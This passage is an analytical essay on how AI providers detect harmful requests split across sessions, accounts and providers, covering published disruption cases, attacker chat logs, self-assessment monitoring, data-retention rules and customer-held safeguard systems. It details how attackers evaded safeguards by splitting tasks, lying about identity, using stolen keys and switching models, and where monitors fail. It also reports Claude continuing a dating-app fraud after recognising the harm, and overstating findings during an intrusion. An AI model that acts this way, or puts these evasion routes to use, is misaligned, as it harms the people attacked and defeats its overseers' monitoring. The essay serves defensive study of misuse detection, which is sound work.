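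Agents may also leave better evidence than the requests in the later study did. An agent's context can include file names, network addresses and output from the system it is working on. Three strangers might well ask for the same kind of program, but they would seldom have agents working on the same company's server in the same week. The log could still be identical in the two worlds, but the second world would be very unlikely, so the fourth assumption would fail, which would help the provider.

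How far the proof applies in practice depends mainly on how many innocent users want each part of a real attack. Small programming functions are probably among the parts with the most innocent users, since developers need them all the time. The study covers only such tasks, and one company's model wrote 98% of the controls. Parts of a biological or chemical task might have far fewer innocent users, which would make D smaller and protection less burdensome. Liao and colleagues note that even the frequency of split requests is unknown, because measuring it would take private records that outside researchers can't access.

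### What lies outside the proof

A provider can get around the limit by obtaining information that isn't in the log or by restricting what attackers can do. The most direct way is to link accounts reliably. If the provider knew which accounts belonged to one actor, it could allow the first parts of a task and refuse the last, without blocking any innocent user. Actors who spread their requests over several providers would still be a problem.

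Making identities costly or scarce limits both the number of accounts and the number of retries. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers but exclude people who can't afford them. They preferred a certificate that gives each person one permanent pseudonym in each community without revealing who they are. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes a related system in which an issuer verifies each person and signs tokens that allow at most k identities per website.

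Such a limit helps most against attacks with many parts. If k is 2 and an attacker working alone needs twelve parts, at least six must go through the same account, where a monitor that checks each account separately could find them. An attacker who needs only two parts could still send each through a different account. The limit also depends on honest issuers, because an issuer that signs tokens without checking can admit any number of identities until websites stop accepting its key.

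People can get around a limit by selling or lending their identities. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that schemes of this kind, including the biometric scheme World ID, work only to the extent that nobody can resell, share or automatically generate the credentials. An attacker may also need less of whatever resource a system demands for admission to create the hundredth account than the first, if several identities can share that resource. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies how much of the resource each additional identity requires.

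Limited permissions instead prevent the actor from combining what the model provides. Sun and colleagues mention restricted tools, isolated environments and authorization for a narrow purpose. A provider could let an agent test a customer's own systems without letting it connect to anyone else's. Such limits suit agents better than chatbots, because anyone can copy a chatbot's answer and use it elsewhere. A filter could reduce what an attacker gains by making answers less detailed, but matched controls would get the same vaguer answers.

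The last way around this limit is to use evidence from outside the service, such as payment records, traces of what a program did when it ran, or a victim's report. Such evidence lets the provider tell the two worlds apart. However, much of it arrives only after the attacker has all the answers. The provider can then still ban the accounts and warn others, but it can no longer refuse the request that completed the task.

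## How providers found real campaigns that split their work

AI companies have identified several campaigns whose operators split up their work, usually after the operators had gotten much of what they wanted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best known. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. Anthropic believes the group worked for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

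The attackers wrote a program that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers also misled Claude about who they were. The program tracked each attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions, which gave the attackers the memory across sessions that a stateless check lacks. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

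Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say which system flagged it. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests and carried out several operations a second, far faster than a person could work.

Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. They would have overstated the damage if they had relied only on the logs, because Claude had sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

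The attackers still did some real damage. They had Claude extract data from one technology company and sort it by its value to intelligence services. There is also evidence that they passed their access to other teams. Banning a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so warning the victims probably did more good than banning the accounts.

Anthropic didn't publish a start date or the number of accounts, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. Even a short delay matters, because at the campaign's peak rate, the about 25 harmful steps that the clustering monitor of Brown, Bhargav and colleagues needed in simulation would have taken less than 15 seconds. Steps in the simulation and operations in the campaign are only roughly comparable, however.

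### Campaigns spread over sessions and accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In four of its hacking cases, the attackers spread their work over sessions or accounts, or hid it among other people's requests. Some used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense:

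| Attacker | How the activity was spread | What linked it | Done before the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of surveillance tools | Small sessions under 16 organizations, each with one user | Not stated | Built and tested tools, but ran no live attacks through Claude |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Parallel projects, with records carried over between sessions | Not stated, but the projects shared tools and infrastructure | Targeted about 50 organizations and took data from or entered at least three |
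| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | Several groups of accounts, plus victims' API keys | Similar methods and aims | Took data belonging to thousands of organizations |
| French-speaking political hacker | Stolen API keys, for a month | Not stated | Gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

The Iranian case is the closest to a split request. The developer divided the projects into web-development tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread fragments of the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the fragments, so the case doesn't show how much splitting helped. Isak and Dressman's tests of fresh sessions found an effect in the same direction.

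A monitor that pooled requests by account would have split the Iranian developer's work across as many as 16 histories. It would have mixed the French-speaking hacker's requests with those of innocent companies, because the hacker used keys stolen from legitimate customers. The companies' ordinary traffic would have made the evidence harder to spot, and a ban would have punished the victim of the theft. A sudden change in how someone uses a key might reveal that it has been stolen, but Anthropic doesn't say what revealed these thefts.

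The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, and at first looked unconnected. Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of one operation. Such evidence can show that people belong to the same criminal circle, but members of a loose collective don't necessarily combine the answers they get. A monitor that treated them as one actor could link requests that were never part of the same task.

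These attackers also worked quickly. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. By contrast, an attacker used one of the stolen AI keys for roughly three weeks.

Investigators sometimes find useful evidence outside the requests, which a monitor that reads only the requests would miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company banned several ChatGPT accounts that it connected to one Russian-speaking operator, who was using them to develop malware. The accounts' users had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. These posts helped OpenAI identify the group behind the accounts.

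### Logs from the attackers' own computers

A provider normally has only the requests sent to its own models. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, instead studied the attackers' own logs. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor save each user's prompts on that user's computer. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed such records online.

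Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* sorts the activity into three groups: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and looking for security flaws. Talos describes its collection as significant but doesn't give the total number of logs or attackers. One case has five sessions, another has 64, and a third has only two, in which the model took more than 4,200 actions. In one case, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files and results but no conversation.

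Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around the models' safeguards. It also found that many attackers didn't need to split anything, because models accepted their unverified claims to have permission. Monitoring across sessions would therefore address only part of the problem. The logs contain no comparison of the same tasks with and without splitting, so they can't show how much splitting helped.

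The clearest example of splitting was a set of campaigns run over months with a toolkit called Hephaestus. The toolkit divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which had the overall goal in its instructions. The operators broke into a series of organizations, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos, which learned of the campaigns from files the operators left behind, found little or no sign that the models objected.

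That doesn't prove that every provider missed the campaigns. A log on an attacker's computer can show that a model complied, but not normally whether the provider later reviewed the requests or opened an investigation. Such toolkits can also run on models that attackers install on their own computers, where no provider can check the requests.

A person's purpose can also be hard to judge, even from logs of many sessions. One researcher had a company's permission to look for flaws in its systems and used AI to document more than 40 findings. The model rightly helped without objecting. In the case with 64 sessions, a Portuguese-speaking operator seemed to do some genuine consulting work but also tried passwords on a server they had acknowledged wasn't part of the target. Talos could not establish whether all of the work was authorized.

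Anthropic had similar difficulty with biology. It searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a few could also have been useful for weapons. Anthropic had already connected each effort to an institution, but it still had to judge what the research was for.

### Work divided among several providers

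OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to do. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models running on the operators' own systems.

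OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead after the refusal because the user brought the status reports back to ChatGPT. If the user had edited them with another tool, OpenAI would have had a record of one blocked request and no sign of the campaign, and could have counted the refusal as a success. Attack success rates measured at one provider have the same weakness, because an attempt counts as a failure even if another model completes the task.

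Other operators divide the work among models from the start. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone they met was human. But about three quarters of the profiles were characters played by Claude. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part, and a third model made profile pictures. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters talked with at least 25,000 people.

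Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm while reasoning but continued. Even a complete record of Claude's conversations would have omitted the other models' work. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other AI companies.

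Strict safeguards at one provider can also leave it with less evidence. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave biology researchers access to Claude. The platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, its developer returned and tried to keep such requests from reaching Claude. If that works, the provider with the stronger safeguards receives only requests that look harmless, as in the two-model attacks that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested.

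Providers can recover some of the missing evidence by sharing what they find with each other. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya, in batches of exactly 50, meant to look like the opinions of ordinary citizens. Anthropic removed the account. The posts had not spread beyond a small network on one platform.

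Providers can't recover requests that none of them received by sharing logs. Talos describes an attacker who switched to a model without safeguards after the first model refused, then completed much of the work. If such a model runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider has logs of those requests to share.

In such cases, investigators may still be able to find what the attacker made. Google Threat Intelligence Group discovered that criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. Google is highly confident, based on the style of the criminals' code, that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, but it doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. Google worked with the tool's developer to address the flaw, and says this may have prevented the attack.

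### Detection before and after the harm

Google's discovery is the clearest example here of detection that may have come early enough to prevent serious harm, and it didn't depend on monitoring requests to a model. The Iranian tool developer may be another example, because Claude helped build and test the tools but didn't carry out live attacks. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether the developer had already used the tools elsewhere.

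In most of the other cases, the provider acted after the attackers had gained a lot. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, dividing the work among sessions so that none revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

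Late detection is more useful against hacking than against a request for dangerous information. A hacked company can change its passwords, close the route the intruder used and look for other damage. Other organizations can check their systems for the same traces. If an attacker only needed instructions, a ban can prevent further questions, but the attacker still has the answers already given.

A monitor meant to prevent harm also has to decide before the model supplies the last missing part, and a mistake immediately affects an innocent user. An investigator can take ten days, obtain evidence from outside the service and wait until the case is strong before banning anyone. The espionage campaign shows that investigators can connect sessions this way, but not that an automatic monitor could have done so in time, or without blocking security professionals who had legitimate reasons to make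 similar requests.

### Why these cases give no detection rate

As with model copying, nobody knows how many campaigns the providers missed. The published cases are only those that somebody found and companies chose to describe. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it has identified, not typical misuse.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem if it also contains only detected cases. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. If all the bans were correct and the company missed another 92 such accounts, it caught 90% of them. If it missed 7,488, it caught 10%. The 832 accounts would look the same in both cases, so analyzing them can't show how many the company missed.

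The reported cases are probably skewed toward long campaigns with repeated methods, which give investigators more to find. Providers would be much less likely to investigate someone who asked three questions from three accounts, so the absence of such cases from the reports isn't evidence that they are rare.

Talos's sample has a different bias, toward attackers who were careless with their files. This could be useful because the attackers' mistakes exposed the cases independently of any provider's monitoring. Suppose researchers recovered logs from 50 accounts that had clearly broken a provider's rules, and the provider had already banned 20 of them. That would suggest a recall of about 40% for this kind of attacker, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

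Talos doesn't report how many of the accounts in its logs the providers had already banned. The ban rate for those accounts would probably be higher than for attackers in general, since people who leave their logs exposed are likely to make other mistakes that help a provider find them.

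## What providers run now and what data it needs

Anthropic now has Claude check its own conversations for misuse, a method called self-assessment (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, 2026). After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction, something like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then writes a short record of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, its priority for human review and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. Users don't see this exchange and it doesn't enter the rest of the conversation, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026).

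The method needs little extra computing because Claude has just processed the conversation and still has the intermediate results in memory. It only has to process the instruction and write a few more words. 凤凰网 puts the extra computing at under 2%, while a separate safety model that rereads everything can use nearly a quarter of a system's computing.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures only agreement with the stronger classifier, although 凤凰网 presents it as the share of violations caught. If 100 conversations involve real misuse and the stronger classifier flags 60 of them, self-assessment would catch about 47 of those 60, plus any of the other 40 that it flagged. Those extra catches would count as false positives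 if the stronger classifier's verdicts were treated as correct. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so the true share of misuse it catches could be higher or lower than 78%.

The figure is even less informative for split requests. Both classifiers label a conversation that contains only request B as harmless and let it through, and the comparison counts this as a correct result.

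Claude learned the task from example assessments that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote based on Anthropic's safety rules. However, Claude also misses the kinds of violations that the stronger model misses. Further training rewarded Claude for using the correct format and getting details right, such as the type of harm and the priority. According to 凤凰网, Claude caught hacking and fraud nearly as well when the researchers left all examples of them out of the training data. Model size mattered much more. In a comparison of four sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest.

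O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model both answers requests and judges them. A small separate filter interprets conversations less well, but a prompt that jailbreaks the main model won't necessarily get past the filter too. This is a serious objection for jailbreaks, and a reason to keep other filters running, as Anthropic does. It matters less for a well-split request, because the user doesn't need a jailbreak and an independent filter that reads the same single conversation would miss the same evidence.

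### From flagged conversations to accounts

Self-assessment judges one conversation at a time, so it is a stateless check. Anthropic makes it part of a stateful monitor by combining the results. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the day's flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags to the safety team.

A simple calculation shows what such a rule can and can't do. Suppose that each account has 20 conversations a day, that errors are independent, and that three flags in a day trigger a review. The first and last rates below are the published ones, and the other two are invented:

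| Type of account | Chance that one conversation is flagged | Chance of a review that day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacker whose requests are well split | 5% | 7.5% |
| Security researcher with permission | 20% | 79% |
| Attacker whose requests are openly harmful | 78% | almost 100% |

Counting flags works very well against open misuse and removes most false alarms about ordinary users. But it selects the legitimate researcher ten times as often as the attacker who splits requests. If that attacker has only three conversations, the method selects them only when all three are flagged, which would happen about once in 8,000 tries.

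The rule also has to account for an organization's size. One with 10,000 innocent conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags, so a fixed limit of three flags would send it to the safety team every night. Grouping by organization also fails to combine the flags of an actor, like the Iranian tool developer, who registers several organizations.

凤凰网 reports two cases of misuse found through self-assessment, both involving a large volume of activity that was harmful in itself. In one, a business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the other, in September 2026, the method led to the discovery of a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams.

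Anthropic decided against using self-assessment to block answers. When tested as a real-time filter, self-assessment cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could tell from each block which wording to change. They learn nothing from self-assessment when it runs silently, but someone who needs three answers could get all three before the nightly grouping.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12, lets the company respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access. A provider can reasonably use the milder measures on weaker evidence, but warning a user who is splitting up a harmful request mainly prompts them to switch accounts.

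### Patterns in the whole population

Clio, the older system, groups conversations from many accounts to study the population rather than any one account. It is supposed to filter out private details long before a person sees the results. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, when the company uses Clio for research or to study overall usage, the system extracts only general patterns.

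This makes it good at finding common misuse that the filters have missed. The newsletter article *What LLM Users Want* reports that Clio found many users getting around the safety classifier for sexually explicit role-play. It also found groups of conversations that the classifier had wrongly flagged or failed to flag. Checking conversations one at a time would reveal such errors much more slowly.

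The same design makes it unsuited to catching split requests, since three requests from three accounts don't form a general pattern. To act on a suspicious group, staff also have to identify its accounts, as they did with the network that asked for search-engine keywords. The privacy protection therefore works best in research, where nobody needs to identify a user.

Anthropic has applied a related method, hierarchical summarization, to Claude's "computer use" feature, which launched in October 2024 and lets the model operate a computer. The method summarizes single interactions and then summarizes those summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and check the details where something looks wrong. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the method as early research.

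### Thirty days of conversations

All of these methods need some record of what users asked. Many business customers had a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, under which Anthropic didn't store their prompts or answers after replying, but it still kept the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its rules.

Those results let a provider count an account's flags, but not reread its requests. If the classifier rated A, B and C harmless, the provider has only those three ratings left and can't later work out that the requests belonged together.

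On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests: jailbreaks that try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and large campaigns such as state espionage or data extortion. The rule applies even when customers use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

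By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can access them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The exception for flagged data resembles the buffer that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested, because both keep the most suspicious material longest. It has the same weakness when no part of a harmful request looks suspicious by itself. Such parts are deleted after a month, so an attacker can still avoid detection by waiting between requests. Few people may be that patient, but keeping everyone's conversations for a year to stop them would be a serious loss of privacy.

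Many businesses objected even to 30 days of data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes Anthropic's later change of policy to their objections. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, most understood why retention helps security, but many couldn't easily accept it, especially in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may see non-public financial information, privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts.

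These rules, like American health privacy law, mostly restrict who may read or hold the data and don't set a maximum number of days for keeping it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes its arrangement for health data as a set of safeguards, such as encryption, access controls and audit logs, rather than a requirement to delete data immediately. The law can also require a provider to keep data that it has promised to discard. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse images in the United States, so it keeps flagged images for review, even from customers with zero data retention.

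### Letting the customer keep the records

OpenAI announced a way around the dispute on August 19, 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule, but Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in September. Both arrangements change who holds the records, though the companies agree that a provider has to examine requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

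Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), entered public beta on November 23, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. With all of its options switched on, it works like this:

1. The customer's conversations go into the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
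2. Automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
3. When they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team looks up the conversations, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

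*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the same monitoring can catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. The older safeguards for customers with zero data retention screened each request separately.

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, gives its own staff slightly more information about each alert. The two systems compare with Anthropic's standard rule as follows:

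| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's systems or, in a planned option, on OpenAI's under the customer's key |
| What the monitor examines | Many requests over 30 days | A rolling window of one customer's traffic | Related interactions |
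| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff receive | The conversation | The customer's report | The type of activity and its severity |

Outsiders can't easily check the privacy claims. When OpenAI announced its system, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details weren't public, so nobody outside the company could confirm that the software traces patterns across conversations without letting any employee read them. OpenAI promised a technical paper with the launch.

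EFS also has drawbacks for customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that a regulated company now has to staff the alert queue itself. At the false-alarm rate for ordinary users in the earlier calculation, a company with 10,000 employees using Claude would get about ten false alarms a day. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. They also lose some features, such as the ability to submit new batches of requests to Anthropic's batch-processing service.

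Alerting the customer makes sense when the culprit is a rogue employee, a thief with a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, because the customer is then the victim and knows best what its staff were supposed to be doing. Its security team can ask a colleague why they wanted B. The answer is evidence from outside the log, which the proof by Sun, Zhao and colleagues shows a monitor needs.

If the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the attacker. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organizations and designed it with large banks and similar companies, for which this risk is small. The risk would be much larger for an unknown firm with a few accounts.

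Separate storage probably also makes it harder to find an actor who spreads requests over several customers. Anthropic says it aims to correlate activity across time and accounts, which is straightforward inside one company's records. But to link a request at one bank to a request at another, the automated systems would have to combine data that each bank keeps under its own key so that nobody else can use it.

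### Known users and wrong flags

A provider can also decide who gets access. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable as generally available and Mythos as limited to approved partners.

Restricted access can make monitoring easier on the general service because it moves some matched controls to a separate model. In the earlier example from the proof, a provider had to block 40 innocent requests for full protection, and one willing to block only ten could reduce attack success to 75%. If half of those 40 requests came from researchers who moved to a restricted model, 20 would remain, and blocking ten would reduce attack success to 50%. But all ten refusals would then fall on people without an approved partnership, such as students, independent researchers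 and small firms.

Knowing a user's purpose can also prevent wrong flags. 凤凰网 reports that an administrator can add a note to the self-assessment instruction saying, for example, that a user is legitimately looking for flaws in a particular open-source program. Claude then stops flagging work on that program but still flags attacks on anything else. This is better than exempting the whole account, because someone who steals the user's key could attack only that program without being flagged. However, the user must explain the project in advance, which isn't always possible in exploratory work.

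Any such system reduces anonymity. Anthropic's photo ID checks, for example, exclude people who can't or don't want to identify themselves. Customers also have unequal privacy options. A bank can keep its conversations in its own storage, but Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention on its consumer plans.

OpenAI lets customers under Private Safety Processing investigate an alert in their own records and share relevant information if they want to appeal or explain legitimate activity. This protects privacy by default, but a customer who wants a decision reversed may have to reveal the conversations the arrangement was meant to keep private. A law firm with privileged documents might be unable to do that, even if it is innocent.

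Monitoring can also miss trusted users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking and logging of flagged biology content in contractors' conversations. Anthropic says that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have gotten a job at one of the vendors involved.

Anthropic could look for misuse afterwards only because it had kept the raw transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people sent during the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search's reliance on stored transcripts is a good argument for retaining them, but a search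 for harmful content could easily miss a harmful request split into parts that each look harmless.

### Sharing signals between companies

Records of how someone uses a single company's model can be split among several operators. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version on Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the EFS safeguards and all the data stays in its environment, according to Pogorelec. If an actor asked for A through Amazon, B through Google and C from Anthropic directly, each company would have a record of only one part. The companies would have to share information to connect the parts, just as they would if the actor had used three different models.

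So far, the known exchanges between AI companies mostly concern actors whom one company has already identified, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the account producing political posts in Kenya. Such a tip reveals little about other users, but it helps only after someone has caught the actor once, which doesn't happen when a person splits a request successfully.

Companies could share weaker evidence earlier, but one company's mistakes would then affect users at the others. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag 1% of innocent users, and their errors are independent. If a flag at one company led to a ban at all five, about 4.9% of innocent people who use all five would lose access everywhere. If a ban required flags from at least two companies, the figure would drop to about 0.1%. In practice, the companies would tend to wrongly flag the same biologists and security researchers, so the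 stricter rule would help those users least.

The alerts that companies now produce are also poorly suited to connecting the parts of a split request. OpenAI's staff see only the type of activity and its severity, which protects the customer but doesn't show whether the activity completes something that began elsewhere. If the parts look harmless to every company, there are no alerts to share. The companies would then have to compare ordinary requests or account identities directly, which the new arrangements keep from even the providers' own staff.
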